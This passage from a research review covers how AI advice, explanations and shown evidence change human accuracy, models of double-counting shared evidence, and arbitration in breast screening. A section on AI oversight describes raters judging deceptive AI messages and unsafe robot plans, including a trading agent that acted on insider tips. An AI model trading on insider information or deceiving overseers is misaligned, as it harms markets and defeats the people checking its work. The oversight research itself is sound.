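In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked about 100 people per condition whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, words for both possible answers, or a display that depended on the AI's confidence. In one version, a human expert chose the phrases. Compared with showing only the answer and confidence, these explanations changed accuracy by between a loss of two points and a gain of one, too little to distinguish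 from no effect. The expert's phrases did about as well as the AI's own, although they could not have reflected the AI's reasons. Participants could already read the whole review, so the highlights gave them nothing new to check.

The skin-cancer experiment by Chanda and colleagues came closer to the dermatologist's situation. After the two rounds described earlier, first without AI and then with its diagnosis, 116 clinicians judged the same 15 images a third time with both the diagnosis and an explanation, which named features of the lesion and marked where they were. The AI used clinicians' own terms because 14 dermatologists had labelled such features in the images used to develop it. Chanda and colleagues reported greater trust and confidence with the explanations, but Berger and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy over the AI's diagnosis alone. The explained round always came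 last, when the clinicians had already seen each image twice, which should, if anything, have favoured it.

Across all 16 conditions, Berger and colleagues found no consistent rise in discrimination or change in willingness to follow the AI. As with plain advice, they had to infer most of the uptake rates from differences between groups, so they could have missed small improvements.

### Evidence without a verdict

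*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people see the evidence an AI has gathered but not its conclusion. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

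Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and single raters 75.1%. Jain and colleagues then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of the AI's output or none of it.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
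|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row. One figure caption gives 69.3% for raters without AI output, but the results for right and wrong AI answers add up to 67.3%.

The raters did not record initial judgements, but comparing the groups gives an estimate of how often they adopted the AI's answers. Raters who saw the AI's full output adopted about half of the correct answers they would otherwise have missed, and about a quarter of the wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided. Raters who saw only quotations and search results adopted 28% of those correct answers and, on balance, none of those wrong ones. Because people were more accurate than the AI on these sentences, seeing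 the full output did little to improve their overall accuracy.

Both groups had the same kind of quotations to check, but the raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse on the AI's mistakes than people with no help. Having something to check was therefore not enough. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, in which case a rater who read only the quotations could reach the right answer.

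The reasoning shown to raters also may not have reflected why the AI gave its verdict. Raters saw one of the runs that had reached the majority verdict, chosen by a second model trained on people's preferences between such outputs. Selecting for what people were likely to prefer may have made the reasoning more persuasive without making it more accurate. A program did confirm that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results.

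Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, even though every score on those sentences was 62% or lower. The "debate" display showed two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. It did not draw raters towards the AI's mistakes or help them where the AI was right, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and some raters may have ignored it.

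The advantage of evidence is not firmly established. Nine assisted groups could be compared with the unassisted one, and the p-value for evidence was 0.023, which would not be significant after a strict correction for nine tests. Evidence was significantly better than either debate or a verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the full output.

Jain and colleagues next let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and gave the other 280 to raters with quotations and search results. Using the raters' majority answers, this combination achieved complementarity, reaching 91.3% on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone. However, some of the assisted raters had practised in earlier rounds, and the researchers had chosen the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result.

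With practice, single raters without assistance improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set in a later round. Quotations and search results no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with confidence scores made them significantly less accurate. Persuasion would be expected to have this effect, because more accurate raters have more correct answers that they could be persuaded to change.

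### Sources, rationales and rival answers

Other experiments with language models have found a similar difference between sources and explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment from 2025 in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that cited sources or whose explanations contained inconsistencies. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Si and colleagues found that ChatGPT's explanations lowered people's accuracy when its answer was wrong.

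*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that sources, like explanations, can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Someone may be reassured by the presence of a source and never open it, in which case it makes the answer more persuasive without helping them check it.

Showing several answers, each with its own rationale, might make a person compare them instead of accepting the first. Shi and colleagues tried this in the condition described earlier, in which raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. These raters scored 7.3 points higher than unassisted raters on questions Sonnet got right by itself but did worse on those it got wrong, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 62.5% without them.

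The raters had trouble choosing even when the right answer was among the candidates. In one set of questions about deceptive AI behaviour, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In a set about values, the figure was 16%. Picking at random from three candidates would have given 33%. The raters didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Either the wrong rationales were more convincing, or the questions misled the raters and the model in the same way.

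### Arguments, research and confirmation bias

The studies in *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, gave people more time and more ways to check. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial judgement and then questioned a GPT-3.5 model, which they knew to be right most of the time. Its direct answer was right on three of each participant's four questions. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for *both* answers before questioning it.

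Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own direct answers were right 75% of the time. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model's direct answer was wrong, the group that had read both arguments was clearly more accurate, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. That group also gave less accurate probabilities overall, perhaps because they were less willing to trust a model that was usually right.

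Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these conversations, the model went on to argue for the right answer. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined information from several replies, or did both. Questioning the model did separate right advice from wrong here, because its mistakes left inconsistencies that a persistent questioner could find. Recchia and colleagues caution that this would not work against a model whose mistaken beliefs were consistent, or one that was skilled at deception.

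In the second study, 106 freelancers could check claims against outside sources. Each answered 48 questions in the same fields. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-generated questions to guide their research.

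The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so the guidance did not improve accuracy. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people did their research without any AI output and also averaged 73%. Two of these ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others did worse than almost all of the 106.

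Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, including the answers that were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who expected GPT-4 to be right could find a source that backed one of its claims and treat that as evidence for its conclusion.

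That is a plausible reading, but the study can't rule out another. The questions were hard, and the sources participants found may have pointed towards the wrong answer whatever they believed beforehand. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to do the same research with or without seeing the AI's answer first. The ten people who saw no AI output were not part of the randomised comparison and were too few to settle the question.

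### Acting on the result

A person who can check an explanation still has to make the effort. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile. Jain and colleagues tested this by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right on at least 80% of the sentences. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters without AI output from about 61% to 67%. But it did not protect raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict, who were still much less accurate on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, some participants received $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

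People also continue to reject good advice after reading the reasons for it, as in experiments described in *The Decision to Verify*. Even with the most helpful display in Jain and colleagues' study, raters were wrong on 14% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the opposite worry for the oversight of AI, that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, in which case the human check would add nothing.

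The best-supported option for a second look is to show evidence without a verdict, but this is hard after a disagreement. If the dermatologist called the mole harmless and the clinic returns it because the AI disagreed, she knows the AI called it malignant. The clinic could hide this by mixing disputed moles with agreed ones and showing the AI's marked spots on all of them. If her errors and the AI's are independent, an equal mix would mean re-examining 580 of the 1,000 moles instead of 290. Jain and colleagues' raters saw the evidence before answering, so it remains untested whether it would help someone who already had an answer to defend.

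## How shared evidence and early advice align human errors with the AI's

A clinic that reviews only disputed moles can't catch a mistake that the dermatologist and the AI system both make. They may separately misjudge a mole because they rely on the same evidence, such as an even colour that makes a melanoma look harmless. Or the dermatologist may see the AI's answer before she has made up her mind and adopt its mistake. If she had judged the mole on her own first, she might have been right, and the disagreement would have prompted a review.

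Collecting her judgement before she sees the AI's answer keeps a record of those disagreements, but it does not remove the effect of shared evidence. That evidence already affects her initial judgement, and it causes further problems when she weighs the AI's answer against her own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of the patients who get a certain scan have a disease. A radiologist notices a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The odds of disease are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An AI system also reports odds of 3 to 1. If the AI's score came from a separate source, such as a blood test, she could multiply the two and get 9 to 1, or 90%. If the score is based on the same shadow, it adds no evidence and the odds are still 3 to 1. Multiplying anyway is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two judgements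 as independent evidence when they are based partly on the same information.

In this case she becomes too confident but keeps the same answer, though double counting can also change the answer. Suppose she also knows that the patient has no symptoms, which is five times as common in people without the disease. Her odds of disease are then 3 to 5, or 37.5%, and her initial judgement is "no disease". The AI has only the scan, so its answer is "disease" at 3 to 1. She already has all the AI's evidence, so the disagreement gives her no reason to change her mind. If she multiplies her odds by the AI's, however, she gets 9 to 5, or 64%, and gives up the better-supported answer.

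With a rare disease the mistake can be much larger. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, from February 2026, gives an example in which one person in 1,000 has the disease. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the same shadow caused both flags, the probability would stay at 6.5%. The doctor needs to know whether the flags are independent before she starts treatment.

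The paper cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected such correlations. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment may have done the same. They were about twice as likely to follow wrong advice about income when three AI systems agreed as when the systems were divided. But agreement between systems is real evidence unless they all draw on the same information, so this result doesn't prove correlation neglect.

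### How much shared evidence a team can tolerate

*A Bayesian Framework* calculates what correlation neglect costs. A person estimates a number, such as the size of a tumour, and her loss is the square of her error. The available evidence is a large pool of equally informative cues, each a noisy measurement of the true number. The person averages the cues she has, and the AI averages the cues it has. The *precision* of an average is one divided by its variance, so someone with twice as many cues has twice the precision. The person's precision is τ_P, the AI's is τ_A, and τ₀ is the precision of what was known before anyone looked at a cue. The overlap parameter is

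λ = cues that both have ÷ all of the AI's cues.

If λ is 0.6, the person already has 60% of the AI's evidence. λ measures shared evidence, whereas φ measures shared mistakes.

The model compares three expected losses:

person alone = 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_P)

AI alone = 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI = 1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T², where T = τ₀ + τ_P + τ_A.

The last formula is for a person who knows how precise she and the AI are but treats their evidence as independent. If it were independent, λ would be 0 and her loss would be 1 ÷ T. The other term is the loss added by overlap. Part of it is unavoidable, because shared cues carry no new information, and the rest comes from counting those cues twice.

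The team achieves complementarity when its loss is the smallest of the three. The table shows where this happens if τ₀ and τ_P are both 1.

| Overlap (λ) | AI precision needed before it helps the person | AI precision above which the AI does better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | any | 5.74 |
| 0.25 | any | 2.56 |
| 0.50 | any | 1.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

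The range narrows because λ appears only in the team's loss, so more overlap raises that loss at every level of AI precision without changing the loss of the person alone or the AI alone. The AI therefore has to be more precise before it helps the person, and it starts to outperform the team at a lower precision than before. In this example, the range disappears when λ reaches 0.75. Above that, the best choice is whichever party is more precise alone.

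When λ is above one half, the person already has most of a weak AI's evidence, and the AI makes her less accurate. Improving the AI can add to the harm at first. At a λ of 0.7, her loss grows until the AI's precision reaches a third of hers, then shrinks, returning to its starting level when that precision is 0.8 of hers. The harm is modest, though. With that overlap, her loss peaks at about 3% above its level without the AI, and no combination of overlap and AI precision in this example raises it by more than 12.5%.

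A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would do at least as well with the AI as either would alone. The paper's conclusion that a strong enough AI eventually does better by itself therefore depends on people not learning to make this allowance.

A more capable AI won't necessarily have less evidence in common with the person. If it gains precision by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, the proportion of its cues that she already has stays about the same. That proportion could fall if the AI gained access to a new kind of evidence, such as data from another sensor. Like Byun and Wilder, the paper suggests training AI systems to supply what people miss.

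### When too little trust helps

The same six researchers extended the model to yes-or-no decisions later in the year. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a person by her awareness of the overlap and her trust in the AI. They express evidence as log-odds, so that multiplying odds becomes adding. A person with no awareness of the overlap answers yes if

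her own log-odds + β × the AI's log-odds

is above zero. Here β is her trust. At a β of 1 she gives the AI's evidence full weight, and below 1 she discounts it.

If the radiologist with the symptom-free patient has a β of one quarter, the AI's 3 to 1 odds count as only about 1.3 to 1, the fourth root of 3. Her combined odds are then about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%, so she keeps her answer, as she should. Her low trust reduces the weight of whatever evidence she double-counts, even though she hasn't noticed that the AI used the same shadow.

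But the same discount would hurt her if the AI's 3 to 1 came from a blood test she hadn't seen. The correct odds would then be 9 to 5 for disease, and she would wrongly stay with "no disease".

Kong and colleagues prove that a weak AI can make such a person less accurate only if

λ > 1 − β ÷ 2.

With full trust, this happens once more than half of the AI's evidence is redundant. With a β of one half, it happens once more than three-quarters is redundant. At a λ of 0.9, an AI would need 80% as much evidence as the person has to help if that person trusts it fully, but 60% if the person has a β of one half.

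Low trust also means that people make poor use of a strong AI. At a λ of 0.5, the AI alone overtakes a fully trusting person's team once it has 1.62 times as much evidence as she does. If her β is one half, the threshold falls to 1.41 times. Training staff to trust AI advice more could therefore make them worse at tasks where the AI is weak and redundant, and better at tasks where it is strong.

### What the ChatBench data can show

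Kong and colleagues then estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a dataset of online workers answering multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered a question and stated a confidence level, then consulted either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b model and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers by 315 workers, all from cases where the AI clearly recommended an option.

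The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. With Llama they reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's 78.7%. The gain was 8 points larger with GPT-4o than with Llama, almost entirely because GPT-4o was right more often. The workers responded to right and wrong answers in much the same way whichever model gave them.

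The estimate of β was 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.246 to 0.322, so the workers gave the AI's information roughly a quarter of the weight a rational person would. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only their confidence and Llama's record.

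Distrust may not fully explain the low β. The researchers measured the AI's information about a question by the share of about 50 attempts in which the model answered it correctly, but the workers saw only a single conversation. A person who can't tell which questions an AI is good at will appear to give its information too little weight even if she trusts it. The 21-point gain also includes any improvement the workers would have made by answering a second time without help.

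ChatBench provides much less evidence about correlation neglect. The researchers' preferred method puts the overlap, λ, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. A second method gives much higher values and reverses their order, with 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. By the preferred method, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At a β of 0.285, an AI could make a person unaware of the overlap less accurate only if λ were above about 0.86. All these estimates are well below that, so harm from double counting was unlikely to appear.

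The data suggest that workers didn't ignore the overlap completely. But the estimate of their awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.3 by one method and 1 by the other, so the data can't show how much they allowed for it. Kong and colleagues also decided which model did better alone by comparing measured accuracies, not with their formulas. ChatBench therefore illustrates the theory but doesn't test its thresholds.

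### When the answer comes before the judgement

In both models, the person already has her own evidence and adds the AI's to it. But someone who sees the AI's answer at the start may never form a judgment of her own.

In the running example with independent errors, suppose the dermatologist sees the AI's answer first. She adopts it in 60% of the cases where she would have disagreed with it, and this rate is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. The table compares the counts per 1,000 moles.

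| | She judges first | She sees the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 782 |
| Only the dermatologist right | 120 | 48 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 102 |
| Disputes | 290 | 116 |
| Dermatologist's accuracy | 80% | 83% |

Her accuracy rises by three points because the AI is more accurate than she is. But their shared mistakes more than triple, φ rises from 0 to 0.57, and the oracle ceiling falls from 97% to about 90%.

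Early advice helps if the clinic simply acts on the dermatologist's answer, but it can lower accuracy if the clinic reviews disputes. It settled 174 disputes in the AI's favour before they could be reviewed, and the AI was right in 102 of them (59%). A reviewer who would have decided more than 59% of those cases correctly would have done better. A reviewer who gets 80% of disputes right would bring the clinic to 91.2% accuracy if the dermatologist judged first, but only to 87.5% if she saw the AI's answer first. The loss is smaller with a weaker reviewer, such as Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers, who were right about 62% of the time.

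The clinicians who saw the AI output from the start could therefore have corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes and still shown the larger benefits that Liu and colleagues found.

### Early advice in the oversight of AI

In an October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues measured how often people corrected an AI's mistakes with and without early advice. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, recruited online, on the 3,957 items described earlier, which came from eight datasets. Depending on the item, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Unassisted committees of three were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The oracle ceiling was 78.0%.

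The study tested two kinds of help, both given before raters answered. One was Sonnet's list of up to three candidate answers. In the other, called *iterative subtask delegation*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview split the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the rest to the rater. The aim was to focus raters' effort on the parts where the model was uncertain.

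The table compares raters given each kind of help with unassisted raters. φ, the assisted ceilings and accuracy where the model was right are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and help | Raters' overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | φ | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 0.39 | 78.0% |
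| Sonnet, candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 0.62 | about 72% |
| Gemini, no help | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 | 76.6% |
| Gemini, subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 0.68 | about 71% |

With subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two points, but the raters corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's mistakes. The share of items on which exactly one party was right fell from 27% to 15%, which would have left a later reviewer with far fewer useful disagreements. With Sonnet's candidate answers, that share fell from 28% to 18%.

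Assisted raters were also worse at recognising danger. On detailed plans that were unsafe for the robot to carry out, committees were right 89.7% of the time without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance, but approving a dangerous plan is usually worse than refusing a harmless one.

### How the raters came to share the model's mistakes

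One item showed a trading agent that had bought shares after receiving insider tips. In its report to a manager, the agent disclosed that it had acted partly on the tips, so the correct answer was "not deceptive". All three unassisted raters gave that answer. Sonnet's list contained both answers, with a rationale for each, and all three raters who saw it chose "deceptive". They were less confident than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have followed the model despite having doubts.

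Subtasks could lead to the same result less visibly. On one item, raters had to choose between two replies to a user who was worried about the effect of streaming on art. Gemini had already answered smaller questions, such as which reply showed more empathy, in ways that favoured the wrong reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters chose the other. The method was designed to have people supply what the model lacked. But on CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none for the rater in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly asked to approve its answers.

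Copying did not cause all of the harm. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and ended with a different wrong name.

### How firm the comparison is

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. Raters in one condition may have been more skilled or more careful than those in another. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

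The advice also differed slightly from the answers used as the benchmark. The models could search the web on two of the datasets when they answered alone, but not when they assisted raters. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered the raters' accuracy by 26 points, and the lack of search may explain part of that drop. On a set of 120 questions about when it is right to treat groups differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. An average over such different tasks depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

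The researchers found and corrected two data problems that had skewed the comparison between the assisted and unassisted conditions. On FACTS, older ratings had brought the unassisted condition to about seven answers per question, compared with about three in the assisted conditions. Because a vote over more answers is more accurate, this made assistance look worse than it was. On CulturalBench, the program that read the answers had discarded a quarter of the unassisted ones because of their format, which made subtasks look better than they were.

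The fall in useful corrections is still the most consistent result. It appeared with both kinds of help, and also among individual raters when each dataset counted equally, at 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 with subtasks. Raters deferring more would also explain the fall, and this fits the individual items.

Anthropic and Google have both released stronger models since, and the study doesn't show how help from those would affect raters.

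### Whether a rule could recover the corrections

The lost corrections matter only if someone could have used them. Shi and colleagues tried to use them through *routing*, in which a rule chooses between the rater's answer and the model's. Across their 260 combinations, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. But the best rule for unassisted raters and Sonnet did slightly better than Sonnet alone, with 68.0% accuracy on all the test items together, compared with 67.0%. The highest accuracy any such rule could have reached was 79.1%.

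The rules failed mainly because they could not detect the model's mistakes. One rule used the model's confidence, measured by how often it gave the same answer in five attempts. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule kept the model's answer in a tie, so it rejected 39 correct human judgements on those tasks. Another rule, fitted to past answers, chose Gemini's answer every time and missed all 418 corrections the raters could have supplied. On the datasets about deception and unsafe actions, three different rules missed about 59% of the available corrections, compared with 3% to 4% on the other datasets.

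With rules this weak, early advice did little measurable harm to combined accuracy. On the full test set, a rule that followed the more confident party was right 66.2% of the time with raters who had received Gemini's subtasks and 65.7% with unassisted raters. In a comparison of individual raters on fewer items, the assisted combination was half a point less accurate, which could be due to chance. Raters who received Sonnet's candidate answers improved on the items Sonnet got right, but this added little to the combined result because routing already used Sonnet's answer on most of those items. On the items Sonnet got wrong, much of the harm remained after routing, and the combination was 7.2 points less accurate than with unassisted raters.

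Early advice reduced the team's potential accuracy, but none of the rules tested so far could have achieved most of what was lost. A skilled human reviewer might have done better. The loss is more serious when human ratings train an AI system, because a rater who repeats the model's mistake rewards the model for making it.

Shi and colleagues propose either collecting a person's judgement before showing the AI's advice or, as Jain and colleagues did, showing the evidence without the AI's verdict. They recommend testing both methods on cases where the model is confidently wrong, because a rule that relies on the model's confidence would never send those cases to a person.

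## Arbitration between human readers and AI in breast screening

Breast-screening programmes used arbitration to settle disagreements between readers before AI systems could read mammograms (breast X-rays). In the UK, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. In *double reading*, two trained readers examine each mammogram, and each decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. When they disagree, one or more colleagues make the final decision. These arbitrators can see what the earlier readers thought, unlike the tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' analysis.

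Most women whose mammograms go to arbitration don't have cancer. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, where about 8 women in 1,000 had breast cancer. For every 1,000 women, the first reader correctly flagged about 5 with cancer and wrongly flagged about 23 without it. Two readers are also more likely to agree about an obvious tumour than about a harmless shadow, so few of the cases they dispute are cancers.

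The Danish readers agreed on 97.2% of the mammograms, and a third, usually more experienced reader arbitrated 7,438 of them. The published accuracy figures imply that 5% to 6% of the women whose mammograms went to arbitration had cancer. The arbitrators recalled half of these women. This caught 91.2% of the cancers in the group, but nine out of ten recalled women did not have cancer.

### Cancers that screening finds late

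A *screen-detected* cancer is one that doctors diagnose after recalling a woman because of her mammogram. An *interval* cancer is found after a clear result and before the next screening, usually because the woman notices symptoms. A *next-round* cancer is found at the next screening, three years later in the UK. Some but not all interval and next-round cancers were already visible on the earlier mammogram, and a better reader might have found those sooner.

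AI systems flag more interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, than human readers do. In the Danish data, Kühl and colleagues set an AI system to the same specificity as the first readers. It flagged 117 of the 558 interval cancers, and the first readers flagged 39. The first readers flagged more of the screen-detected cancers, 1,252 of 1,475 against the AI's 1,156. That comparison favours people, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the human readers recalled the woman. Still, the AI and the first readers missed different cancers. Whether women benefit depends on what the arbitrators do when only the AI flags a mammogram.

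### AI in place of the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined that question with practising readers. They selected 50,000 women, half from each of two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up records. Google's AI system could not process 4,354 of them, for example because they had implants or an unusual number of images, and another 44 had incomplete or conflicting records. That left 45,602 women, of whom 723 were diagnosed with cancer within the 39 months.

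Every woman was in both arms of the study. The human arm used the opinions that the first and second readers had given at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every woman whom at least one reader had flagged. Applying these rules to both arms produced 8,732 cases for arbitration.

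Twenty-two readers from the two centres worked through the cases in pairs. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and the previous one, if any, then at the earlier opinions, and agreed on a decision. In the AI arm, the earlier opinions were the first reader's notes and a copy of the images with boxes around areas the AI had marked as suspicious. Warren and colleagues also had the human arm's cases arbitrated again, so any tendency to judge differently in a study than in a clinic affected both arms.

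After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The researchers aimed to show that the AI arm was at most five percentage points worse on either measure, and it met that standard easily. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity was −0.7 to 3.2 points, so the study doesn't show that the AI arm found more cancers.

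Sensitivity was only about one half because of the long follow-up. Of the 723 cancers, the original screening detected 352 and, by definition, missed the 136 interval cancers and 235 next-round cancers. A panel that repeated every original decision would therefore have had a sensitivity of 48.7%. On the screen-detected cancers alone, sensitivity was 92.3% in the AI arm and 92.6% in the human arm.

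### What arbitration removed

The table shows both arms before and after the panels' decisions. In the "before" figures, a woman counts as recalled if either reader, human or AI, flagged her.

| | Human arm before | Human arm after | AI arm before | AI arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers found (of 352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers found (of 136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
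| Next-round cancers found (of 235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers found (of 723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403, a lead of 70. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347, a lead of nine. The AI arm lost its lead entirely among interval and next-round cancers, which the AI might have helped doctors find years earlier.

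In the AI arm, the panels cleared about 3,900 women who did not have cancer, or roughly 33 for every woman with cancer whom they failed to recall. In the human arm, they cleared about 2,300, a ratio of roughly 42 to one. Both the first reader and the AI missed the remaining 250 cancers in the AI arm, so those cases never reached a panel.

A companion study of the same AI system shows how much an evaluation can overstate the gain in cancer detection if it leaves out arbitration. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the records of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. They estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7% before arbitration. The same calculation on Warren and colleagues' figures gives a gain of about 17% before arbitration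 and less than 3% after it.

### Whether the panels were wrong to overrule the AI

The panels overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who turned out to have cancer, of whom 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, so they were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled the AI. Recalling all 2,400 of these women would have raised the number of recalls in the AI arm from about 1,800 to about 4,200 and found at most 93 cancers sooner.

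The 96% is a poor measure of the panels' skill because so few of the women had cancer. A better test is to compare how often the panels overruled the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Among women without cancer, they overruled it 74% of the time. For screen-detected cancers, they rejected only about 4% of its correct recalls. But for cancers that the original screening had missed, where the AI had most to add, they overruled it about as often as they did for women without cancer. The published rates imply that the AI had flagged about 105 of those 371 women and that the panels overruled it on 80 of them, or 76%.

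One reason is that the AI made many of its correct recalls on the wrong grounds. For 84 of the 93 women, independent experts had marked where the cancer was on the mammogram, or where it later appeared.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other, harmless areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only harmless areas | 36 |

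In those last 36 cases, a panel that examined the box and saw harmless tissue judged the evidence correctly, even though the decision later counted as an error in the woman's records. We would expect some of the AI's flags to match later cancers by chance. The AI flagged 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers without detecting any sign of the disease.

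The panels' decisions are most likely to have been real mistakes for the 24 women in whom the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. Even in these cases, the panels may have had good grounds for overruling the AI. Three-quarters of the 93 women for whom they overruled it had an earlier mammogram for comparison, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, so if a spot looked the same as it had three years before, the panel had a reason to dismiss it that the AI lacked. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the readers said that the earlier images had changed their decision about as often in the overruled cases (66%) as in other arbitrated cases (60%).

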